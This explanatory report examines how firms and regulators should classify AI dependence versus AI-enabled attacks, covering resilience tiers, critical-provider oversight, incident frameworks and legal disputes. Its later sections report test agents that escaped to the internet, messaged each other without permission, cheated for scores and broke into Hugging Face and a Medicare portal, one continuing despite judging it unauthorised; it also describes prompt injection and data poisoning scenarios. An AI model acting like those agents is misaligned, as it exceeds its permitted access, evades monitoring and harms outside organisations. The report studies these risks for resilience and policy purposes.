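The grid in the second step rates a component on criticality and substitutability. Criticality is high or low, depending on how badly losing the component would disrupt an important service. Substitutability has three classes. A component is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. It is degradable if the service could continue within its tolerance in a reduced form or without AI, for example through manual work or fixed rules. It is irreducible if the firm has no workable fallback. Shelby combines the two ratings into four tiers.

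| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Seek assurance from the provider, plan an exit, inform the board and work to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the component and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Monitor it and keep it from spreading into critical services |
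| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Rely on ordinary monitoring and change control |

The screening model in the bank example is highly critical because payments wait for its result. If the bank can go back to fuzzy matching and analysts, the model is degradable and belongs in Tier 2. Otherwise, it belongs in Tier 1.

Shelby holds that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Manual work counts as a fallback only if the firm has enough staff to do it, they can still work without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. Otherwise Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the dependency as irreducible, however the firm's risk register classifies it.

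Many banks could fail this test by cutting staff to save money. Huyut's results suggest that investigators would have far more alerts to check without the model. A bank that had cut its team to match the smaller number of alerts would have a written procedure but far too few people to follow it. Shelby describes a similar case, in which a firm handles customer queries with an AI assistant and keeps a call centre as its fallback. Each round of cuts at the call centre moves the assistant closer to Tier 1, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

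The bank could test its fallback directly by switching off the model for an hour and counting how many payments still went out on time. The Prudential Regulation Authority warns that tests should not create a material risk of disruption, so a cautious bank might start by having its analysts work through a past day's alerts without the model.

A bank using a fallback may also have to put some payments ahead of others. In the Bank of England's stress test, some participants processed nothing during the disruption, in part because they thought rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from favouring anyone. Mackinnon and Benjamin report that, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, prioritising payments to protect markets or financial stability is unlikely to break those rules, and rigidly processing payments in the order they arrived is more likely to. A bank without its model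 could therefore give its analysts the most important payments first, if it had the data to identify them.

The framework is still a proposal. Shelby illustrates it with three invented cases and does not report a trial at a real firm. The ratings rest on judgement, so two assessors could put the same component in different tiers. Shelby also concedes that the third step is much harder when a firm uses an outside provider's model, because the firm cannot see inside it and the provider may change it without notice. The bank in the example uses such a model. It can still check answers against known cases, but it may be unable to find out why the answers have changed.

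### Providers that many firms share

A bank can rate its own reliance on a provider, but it cannot see how many other banks rely on the same one. Financial authorities are better placed to find out. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests indicators for four properties of outside AI providers: criticality (whether firms use the provider for work that cannot stop), concentration (how few providers the sector shares), substitutability (how hard it would be to switch) and systemic relevance (how far a failure would spread). An authority can assess all four without predicting whether the provider will suffer an attack or an accident.

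Few authorities were collecting such information when the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many asked firms whether they used AI from outside suppliers, but only a few asked how critical those uses were. Firms could usually choose whether to answer, and authorities disagreed about what counted as AI. The board found that firms still appeared to make limited use of generative AI in critical functions, and warned that growing use could create critical dependencies.

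Britain and the European Union have gone beyond monitoring and put some shared suppliers under direct oversight. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names the first four critical third parties, the companies through which Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle serve the UK or the wider region. They came under the regime on 13 July 2026. The Bank of England and the two financial regulators can now demand information from them, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them.

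The Treasury chooses the companies, usually on the regulators' recommendation. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *Critical third parties*, the test is whether disruption to a company's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Again, the test does not specify a cause. Oversight covers only services that matter to the whole sector, and banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

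The EU published its list earlier, on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets chose the companies. They collected the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, then assessed each provider's importance to the system, its role in firms' critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. They notified the providers that met the criteria and gave them a chance to respond. According to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, the list has 19 companies, including Bloomberg, IBM, Orange, Tata Consultancy Services and the large cloud companies.

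Neither list includes a company that mainly develops AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, but EU supervisors expect that to change. In Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* (2 December 2026), DORA's joint oversight director Marc Andries said AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm on the list "sooner rather than later". EU law also lets a provider that does not automatically qualify opt in, so AI companies may not have to wait for the authorities to choose them. A designated company from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months.

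The remarks followed a Google Cloud outage in October that affected several European firms for hours and a 24-hour Microsoft outage in November. At the same event, Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Bank of France, warned that a failure, a cyber-attack or a service disruption could hit many financial institutions at once and threaten the whole system. For a supervisor concerned with the financial system, how many banks lose the service matters more at first than why they lost it.

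Oversight can make a provider better prepared, but it cannot guarantee access. No British or EU supervisor could have lifted the US export controls on Anthropic's models, so a bank that relied on those models would still have needed its own fallback.

### An attacker who hits the fallback too

Supporters of separation can object that a bank which ignores causes may prepare for the loss of its main model but assume its backup will work. One attack might compromise both. If the bank has tuned both models on the same file of analysts' past decisions, anyone who tampers with that file can corrupt both, even if the models come from different providers.

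The British method can address part of this objection because it does not rely on the odds of two failures coinciding. The bank sets its tolerance without regard to probability, and the Prudential Regulation Authority does not expect it to spend much time on the relative probability of its test scenarios. The bank can therefore test the loss of both models. Mackinnon and Benjamin suggest something similar, since a test may produce useful results only if the bank assumes that controls such as the first backup have failed.

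However, the rules do not require firms to stay within tolerance in implausible scenarios, and an attacker can make a scenario plausible when chance alone would not. Accidents are unlikely to corrupt two unrelated providers' models in the same way on the same day, but it is much easier to imagine an attacker with access to the bank's files doing so. The bank therefore needs people who think about attackers to help draw up its scenarios, even though its tolerance is the same for every cause.

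It also needs them when it chooses a fallback. A second data centre that instantly copies every change protects well against a fire, but it will also copy an attacker's changes. Firms have responded with immutable backups, which nobody can alter once they are made. The British regulators described such measures in the Bank of England's *Effective practices* (2025). A lawyers' summary, Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025), also mentions separate recovery facilities that keep intruders away from a firm's live systems. Many firms test whether they can switch to a third site or a stand-in service. The most mature firms measure their tolerances by the value and volume of transactions and the users affected, as well as by time. These examples come mainly from large, complex firms, so a small bank may have much less in place.

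Fuzzy matching gives the bank in the example some of this protection because it does not learn from the file of past decisions. But it uses the bank's copy of the sanctions list, which an attacker could also alter, so the bank would need a protected copy of that too.

The cause can also determine how long customers wait. After an attack, firms may disconnect from shared financial systems and from each other to stop it spreading. Mackinnon and Benjamin note that a confirmed attack makes disconnection more likely and reconnection slower, and that some workarounds fail once a firm has disconnected. Participants in the stress test acknowledged that independent assurance that it was safe to reconnect might take longer to get than their own tolerances allowed. It might also take longer than the tolerance set by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, under which firms should be able to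 complete payments by the end of the day they are due. The claim that customers lose the same service whatever the cause is therefore strongest at the start of an incident. A provider that fails because of a misconfiguration may be back within hours, while banks may keep a hacked provider disconnected long after its systems are working again.

Protecting the service whatever the cause does not require a separate tolerance for attacks. A bank can keep one limit for its payment service, include attacks among its scenarios and let security specialists help design the fallback. Shelby's framework offers less help with that design, because it concentrates on AI as a dependency and only outlines AI as a threat. Shelby says that the case where an AI-enabled attack degrades a service that itself runs on AI needs its own treatment. A bank can add that case to its scenarios, but it would still have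 to work out how far its reliance on the model had made the attack worth attempting.

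## The case for treating dependence and attack as one risk

Suppose an intruder uses AI to get into the bank's network and hides an instruction in the case notes that the screening model reads. The model follows the instruction and clears a sanctioned company's payments. AI is then the attacker's tool, the route to the payments and the asset the attack corrupts. If the bank keeps separate risk registers, its security team may record a minor intrusion, because the intruder took no data, and its operations team may record some wrong answers from the model. Neither entry shows that the intrusion caused the wrong answers.

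Separate registers can also understate the expected loss. Say the bank puts the chance of such an attack succeeding at 1% a year and the damage at £10 million, for an expected loss of £100,000 a year. If the bank then lets the model clear twice as many payments, a successful attack would do twice the damage, and the larger prize might attract enough extra attempts to double the chance of success.

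| Who makes the estimate | Chance | Damage | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either team, before the change | 1% | £10 million | £100,000 |
| Security team, updating only the chance | 2% | £10 million | £200,000 |
| Operations team, updating only the damage | 1% | £20 million | £200,000 |
| Both teams together | 2% | £20 million | £400,000 |

Each team finds an increase of £100,000, but the true increase is £300,000 because reliance raises the chance and the damage together. People who want to treat dependence and attack as one risk worry about the amount the teams miss.

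### AI as a risk beneath other risks

Writing for GARP, a professional association of risk managers, Yee-Sobraques (2026) argues in *The Infinite Surface* for treating dependence on AI and attacks through it as one risk. She calls AI a "meta-risk" that makes other risks worse, for example by speeding up a supply-chain compromise or making a fraud more convincing. She therefore objects to the World Economic Forum's practice of ranking AI beside cyber insecurity and supply-chain disruption, as if a firm could manage AI separately from them. Risk managers usually work from a list of places where trouble can enter, and she believes AI creates too many to list.

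Her evidence is five cases, in which AI played different roles.

| Case | What happened | AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong fraud, 2024 | An employee wired $25 million after a video call with a fake finance chief | Attacker's tool |
| Bybit theft, 2025 | Malicious code changed what the cryptocurrency exchange's authorised signers saw on screen | None described |
| Pravda network, from 2022 | Pro-Kremlin articles flooded web archives that supply training data | Target |
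| EchoLeak, 2025 | Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft Copilot leak files | Target and route in |
| Claude Code espionage, 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's coding tool into attacking about 30 organisations | Attacker's tool |

The cases show that AI can be "the threat actor, the exploit vector, and the vulnerable asset", as Yee-Sobraques puts it, but no single case clearly shows all three. Her account of the Bybit theft doesn't mention AI, and she also cites the theft as an incident with a traceable entry point. None of the five cases involves a firm whose service stopped because an attacker had damaged its model. They support the claim that AI appears in many kinds of attack better than they support the claim that dependence and attack form one risk.

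Yee-Sobraques also leaves ordinary failures out of the merger. She classes hallucination, drift and other model quality problems as "operational risks, but not systemic ones", and expects the industry to eliminate them through standardisation, as it did with earlier technologies. Her view is plausible for a fault in one bank's own settings, but less so for a model that many banks share. If a provider's update made the model treat abbreviated names as different companies, every bank that used it to screen payments could release some it should have blocked, all on the same day.

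### Five risk dynamics

*SoK*, the August 2026 survey of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, describes the connections in more detail. The title stands for systematisation of knowledge, a kind of paper that organises existing research. Its five authors work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They sort the ways in which AI changes security into five "risk dynamics":

1. **Capability emergence.** AI gives attackers and defenders new abilities. Attackers need less expertise and can work faster, while defenders have to show that a new tool is safe before they rely on it.
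2. **Infiltration pathways.** An attacker can compromise a system before its operator switches it on, through training data, model files or the documents that the AI consults. Staff who use unapproved AI tools open another path.
3. **Cross-system propagation.** A failure spreads because several systems share a model, a data source or a chain of automated decisions.
4. **Control authority.** The people formally in charge lose control in practice, because they trust the AI too readily or it acts faster than they can check.
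5. **Response capacity.** An organisation may lack the staff, tools or plans to detect a failure, contain it and recover.

The order can vary, and several dynamics can occur at once. Poor response capacity also does harm before an incident, because an operator without an inventory of its AI systems is less likely to notice a compromised one.

The CSIRO researchers give the example of a company that runs electricity transmission lines and buys an AI assistant to help its staff sort incidents, plan maintenance and make control-room decisions. The assistant looks up engineering manuals, past incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and supplier advisories.

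While the grid is under stress, an attacker tampers with one of these sources. The assistant then recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe, such as taking a line out of service when the neighbouring lines cannot carry the extra power. The operator on duty has little time, incomplete information and a screen full of alerts. The advice seems to follow procedure, so the operator accepts it.

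The action can cause trouble without breaking any equipment. It may change protection settings or the assumptions used to dispatch power, which puts more strain on neighbouring systems. Other software may reuse the same false information, so correcting the first mistake does not remove the rest. Recovery is slow because engineers take time to suspect the assistant, few people have practised for such an incident, and the company and its supplier haven't settled who is responsible for the assistant.

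A taxonomy of attack types would classify parts of this event as data poisoning, prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI reads) or supply-chain compromise. These categories describe how the attacker got in, but not why the operator believed the advice, how the false information reached other tools or why nobody could stop it quickly. Most of the damage happened at those later stages, where the company had its best chances to limit it.

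The later stages do not need an attacker either. An out-of-date manual could lead the assistant to give the same advice, and the operator would be just as likely to accept it. The scenario therefore also supports protecting the service whatever the cause. Capability emergence is the dynamic that most clearly distinguishes the attack, since AI may have helped the attacker choose a convincing false instruction.

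### How much the survey establishes

The researchers screened 250 documents, kept 226 and coded them against 50 questions, ten for each of five dynamics. One document could count towards several dynamics. New capabilities appeared in 157 documents, infiltration in 65, control in 40 and response in 35. Only 23 dealt with propagation, although the case for a single risk depends heavily on failures spreading from one system to another. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is sparse, and that the counts reflect what people have written about, not how often incidents happen.

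The survey shows that researchers, companies and government agencies repeatedly describe these mechanisms, but not that they combine as in the grid scenario, which is an illustration rather than a real incident or a simulation. The survey team also chose the five dynamics before coding the documents, and recognises that this could favour evidence that fits them. The main search ended in January 2026, before most of that year's incidents.

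In the rest of the paper, the researchers propose five criteria for judging whether a safeguard would work in real infrastructure, covering speed of containment, explanations operators can use, resistance to attack, control of suppliers and incident response. They have not tested whether operators who meet these criteria suffer fewer or shorter failures.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

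The US government has already treated dependence on an AI supplier as a security risk, even though no attack had occurred. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, while the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

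The Pentagon's reasons included both dependence and attack. In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, that it could contain hidden backdoors, and that Anthropic could disable it during a military operation. In the terms used for the bank, these risks are silent degradation, an attack on an AI system and withdrawn access, respectively.

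Hegseth acted under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results because the laws define supply-chain risk differently. One law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic under that law on 27 August. She read it as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down its models once the Pentagon deployed them, and that the government no longer relied on the claim that it could. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

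The second law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under that law by 2-1 on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation and did not require a bad motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas accepting the Pentagon's worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

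Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, presents the Pentagon's case as a concern about dependence, since a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations that rely on it. Anthropic held that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

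The Pentagon's concern about dependence was reasonable, because a weapon that needs a model may fail if the model refuses a task. But each problem in Michael's memo had a more specific remedy. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers already tested each new Claude model before use, and Lin noted that the record contained no explanation of why these tests would miss drift or hidden biases. She added that the Pentagon could have removed Claude through ordinary procurement.

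Excluding a supplier also creates problems for the services that rely on it. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Three days later, the Department of Health and Human Services was still asking its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

### The House report on Chinese models

In a November report, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) made a similar argument about private companies. The report concerns Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. The chairmen compare them with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress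 later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because companies can rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

The chairmen's concern is partly commercial, because some new licences require large users to negotiate separate agreements and China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They also warn that attackers can strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model for a few thousand dollars. They cite public reports that an intruder who breached several South Korean financial institutions used a tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists their proposed remedies, which include keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive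 functions in critical infrastructure.

The committees studied three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, Anysphere built a coding model on one from Moonshot AI, and DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), all three said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much when companies pay by the amount of text processed. DoorDash said it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and checks model files against cryptographic hashes. These checks can show whether someone has altered a file since its release, but not whether the developer trained a weakness into the model.

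Uren finds the report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks, since any AI system might have flaws that tests miss. He thinks the bigger danger is that American developers will lose the market to cheaper rivals. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere has nevertheless told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

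Combining dependence and attack makes the remedies harder to judge. If Airbnb stopped using a Chinese model, criminals could still download one. A ban might also increase dependence on outside providers. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep using it when an outside provider has an outage or has to suspend access, as Anthropic did in June 2026. In a letter published with the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen acknowledged that these models offer companies an alternative to relying on a few proprietary providers.

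### Choosing a control and estimating a loss

A risk category is useful if it helps a firm decide what to do or estimate how much it might lose. Yee-Sobraques weakens her case on the first count by conceding that no single control would have covered more than one of her five incidents. An employee could have exposed the fake finance chief by calling the real one on a known number, but a phone call would not have stopped Copilot from leaking files. Knowing that both incidents involved AI does not help a firm find either control.

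She proposes that firms measure their average time to containment. *SoK* has a similar measure, which runs from the start of the unsafe behaviour until staff confirm they have contained it, including time spent checking alerts and getting approval. The measure would expose a bank that detects problems quickly but takes hours to authorise a response. But it works equally well for accidents, so a bank could add it to its existing resilience tests without merging any risk categories.

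Tracing the connections is more useful for choosing controls. Yee-Sobraques wants firms to map what each AI tool can reach before they deploy it. The CSIRO researchers recommend "bounded deployment", which means limiting what an AI system may do and making its actions reversible. The bank could let its model release small payments but require an analyst to approve large ones. That limit would reduce the damage from either a poisoned model or a bad update, provided the analysts checked the payments themselves instead of just agreeing with the model.

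The merged category is less useful for estimating losses. Neither Yee-Sobraques nor the CSIRO researchers estimate how much reliance raises the chance of an attack, so the £400,000 in the bank's calculation depends on an assumption that reliance doubles that chance. The missing amount also arises only in attacks on the model itself, because greater reliance on the model does not make a provider's routing error or a fraud by fake video call more likely.

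Attacks on important AI systems need a joint estimate, while outages and AI-enabled fraud can usually be estimated separately. A bank can make the joint estimate without merging its registers if each model's entry lists both the services that rely on the model and the ways an attacker could reach it. The security and operations teams would then have to agree on one figure for its payment-screening model and revise it whenever the bank gave the model more payments to clear.

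## Whether an incident can be placed in a single category

A firm can separate attacks from ordinary failures only if the people recording an incident can tell which it was. Supporters of separation expect the recorders to be able to do this in most cases, at least after an investigation. People who want to protect the service whatever the cause doubt that the answer will come in time to be useful. People who treat dependence and attack as one risk expect many incidents to be both.

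### Six events under five frameworks

The table below classifies six events under the Basel event types, DORA, NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, the MIT AI Risk Repository and the Financial Stability Board's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025). FIRE is a standard form on which financial firms can report incidents to authorities. It defines 87 items of information, 39 of them optional, and national authorities may adopt all, part or none of it. Accidents and attacks go on the same form because many authorities already treated cyber incidents as one kind of operational incident.

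When it compared existing forms, the Financial Stability Board found that they often confused an event with its cause. Some listed phishing as a type of incident, for example, although phishing is a way in and the event itself might be a data breach. FIRE therefore has separate fields for what happened, what caused it and what harm followed. The causes fall into six families, which contain 27 specific causes:

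- internal process failures, such as unclear responsibilities;
- human causal factors, such as mistakes and poor management;
- information system failures, such as badly controlled changes or too little capacity;
- external dependency failures, in which a supplier lets the firm down through an operational fault, a security breach or a business decision;
- hazards, whether natural or caused by people;
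- malicious acts, such as ransomware.

A firm can report several causes for one incident. It marks each as either a root cause, which must have led to the incident, or a contributory cause, which could have led to it only in combination with other failings.

The table classifies each event from the position of the bank that suffers it, so in the last row the bank is the third party. The entries apply each framework's definitions and are not rulings by the bodies that wrote the frameworks. A dash means the event has no natural place in that framework.

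| Event | Basel event type | FIRE cause | DORA | NIST profile | MIT repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider outage after a bad configuration change | Business disruption and system failures | External dependency failure (operational) | ICT-related incident | – | Human, unintentional |
| Unannounced model update that raises false declines | Execution, delivery and process management | External dependency failure (operational) | ICT-related incident, if security includes accuracy | – | AI, unintentional |
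| Flood of costly requests | External fraud if deliberate, otherwise business disruption | Malicious act if deliberate, otherwise information system failure | Cyber-attack if malicious, otherwise ICT-related incident | Secure if deliberate, otherwise – | Human, intentional or unintentional |
| Poisoned data source | External fraud, or internal fraud by an insider | Malicious act | Cyber-attack | Secure | Human, intentional |
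| Outage caused by a rushed security patch | Business disruption and system failures | Information system failure (change control) | ICT-related incident | – | – |
| AI agent that breaks in while pursuing a legitimate task | Probably external fraud | Unclear | ICT-related incident, or cyber-attack if malicious | Thwart, if the agent counts as an attacker | AI, intentional |

Basel and FIRE often classify an incident differently because a bank uses the Basel types to record what happened and FIRE's causes to record why. The provider's outage and its model update have the same FIRE cause because both began with a supplier, but they have different Basel types because only the outage stopped the service. If the bank's own engineer had made the bad configuration change, the Basel type would be the same, but the FIRE cause would be an information system failure.

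The model update is also hard to classify within a single framework. Under DORA, it is debatable whether a model that nobody tampered with compromises the security of the firm's systems by giving wrong answers. Under FIRE, the bank might report a business-driven failure if the provider knowingly accepted worse answers to save time or money. In the MIT repository, someone classifying the false declines would name the AI as the cause, but someone classifying the update might name the provider's staff.

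The flood has two answers in every column because the event's description leaves out who sent the requests. A bank that could see only a growing queue would also be unable to choose between them. FIRE lists denial of service among malicious acts, although its definition of the term describes only the effect on users. If the bank's own software had repeated the requests by mistake, the entry for capacity and performance would fit better.

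All five frameworks treat the poisoning of the data source as deliberate, but none of FIRE's ten kinds of malicious act clearly covers an outsider who tampers with the data a model uses. The bank would probably have to choose "unspecified malicious act". If the attacker had poisoned the data at the provider, the bank could instead report an external dependency failure of the security kind. Anyone who counted attacks by adding up the malicious acts would then miss it.

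NIST's profile has a dash wherever there is no attacker, because its three focus areas all concern security. The rushed patch comes closest to fitting, because the Thwart focus area covers preparing for attackers who use AI and the outage was a side effect of such preparation. The MIT repository has no place for the patch because no AI system caused the outage or failed in it. People rushed the patch because they feared AI-enabled attacks, but the Basel, FIRE and DORA categories do not show that either. These dashes are not necessarily defects, because neither the profile nor the repository was designed as an incident form. NIST wrote its profile to help organisations plan their security, and the MIT repository is a catalogue of risks.

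Five of the six events therefore have a reasonable place in most of the frameworks once an investigator knows what happened, and the remaining disagreements are mostly about what the categories are for. The classification of the sixth, the agent, can remain in doubt even after the investigation has finished. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show why.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole operation to an autonomous AI agent system but names neither the model nor the people behind it. The company treated the event as an attack. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought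 in forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. The main one was a research model it did not plan to release. The models ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet.

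The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Stuck agents began leaving messages for one another, which they were not supposed to be able to do, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. They got onto the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers. At Hugging Face they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents already had the answer to their task but wrongly believed that the grading software would require more, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

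OpenAI concluded that the agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". It traced their behaviour to patterns of cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. It also faulted its own precautions. The tests lacked monitoring that OpenAI used on many other training runs and that would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, one internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission.

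The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as strongly believing that "there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but adds that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Delangue called the incident possibly the first of its kind and praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

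The same agents had already caused an ordinary outage on 4 July, when their heavy use of an internal OpenAI service for software packages made it unavailable. One pattern of behaviour thus led to a loss of availability at OpenAI and, a week later, a loss of confidentiality at Hugging Face.

Hugging Face also lost the use of some AI models while responding to the intrusion. Its staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used a downloaded model on its own computers instead, and advises other defenders to have one ready. The case gives some support to treating dependence and attack as one risk, since the intrusion created a sudden need for models that were then blocked. But the blocked requests and the intrusion had different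 causes and remedies, so a firm could also record them as two linked incidents.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

The second incident happened before the first but became known later. It involved a website where Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, publishes statistics for researchers. In June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent had to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into the Medicare website early on 19 June, Australian time.

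The agent obtained public and non-public material, including aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. It also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review prompted by the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. It sent the message to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff saw it about 36 hours later.

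Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the agent in terms that would fit a human intruder, saying that it met blocks, found a way around them and "didn’t accept no for an answer" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the access unauthorised and the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. These descriptions are compatible because Albanese was describing the agent's conduct, OpenAI its own intentions, and Marles whether the access was permitted and how much harm it did.

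ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the government then asked a new taskforce to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, lawyer Blaine Hattie explained that an AI agent is not a legal person, so in law it cannot intend or know anything. A prosecutor would have to prove intention or knowledge on the part of the person or company that deployed it, which is very hard when the agent did something they neither directed nor foresaw.

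Others thought this was too lenient on OpenAI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales called the company's security "woeful" and wanted Australia to prosecute it. Dana McKay of RMIT University objected to the word "misaligned" because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, told Jose and Thomas that governments should consider enforcing existing laws on computer intrusion before writing new ones.

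HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law and that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. It plans mandatory safety standards, a new regulator and deadlines for reporting harm caused by AI. It will also consider a new offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. That offence could apply to a careless operator without proof that the operator intended a break-in or that the agent was capable of intent.

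### Whose intent to record

Suppose the same agents had broken into a bank that reports on FIRE's form. The bank's staff might choose "web application targeting" as the cause, because its definition covers actions that compromise the security of an online service and does not mention motive. But that cause falls under malicious acts. A neutral alternative is "human-induced hazard", which includes technological hazards, but it would group the break-in with environmental damage.

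The bank would also have to say where the incident came from. FIRE defines a threat actor as someone "believed to be operating with malicious intent". On 16 July the bank could have chosen "threat actor" in good faith. By 21 July it would probably have had to change its answer to "other", or to "third party" if it already did business with OpenAI, even though the intrusion itself had not changed.

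The remaining frameworks classify the break-in differently. Basel's external fraud type covers acts of a kind intended to defraud, steal or get round the law, so the bank could arguably use it without proving what this intruder wanted. Under DORA, the break-in is an ICT-related incident whether or not it was malicious, but it is a cyber-attack only if it was. The Thwart area of NIST's profile covers adversaries who use AI, but here the AI was acting without one. In the MIT repository, the break-in counts as intentional because taking answers from someone else's server was an expected result of the agents pursuing their goal.

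The classification would differ again if the bank had been running the agent. The victim would record an outside intrusion, while the operator would be dealing with failures in testing, monitoring or management. The break-in might not count as an incident at the operator under DORA if the operator's own data and services were unharmed.

Recording the agent's intent usefully draws attention to how the agent behaved. The main argument for separating attacks from accidents is that an adversary searches for weak points and adapts to defences, and OpenAI's agents did both. A security team that classified the break-in as a provider outage and waited for someone else to fix it would have left the intruder free to continue.

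The evidence for an agent's intent is much weaker. The victim sees only the agent's actions, while the operator has the reasoning text the model produced as it worked. In this case, OpenAI published extracts in which one agent described the activity as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others called it unethical and refused to take part. A single label for the group would hide that disagreement. It is also uncertain how well such text reflects what drives a model's behaviour.

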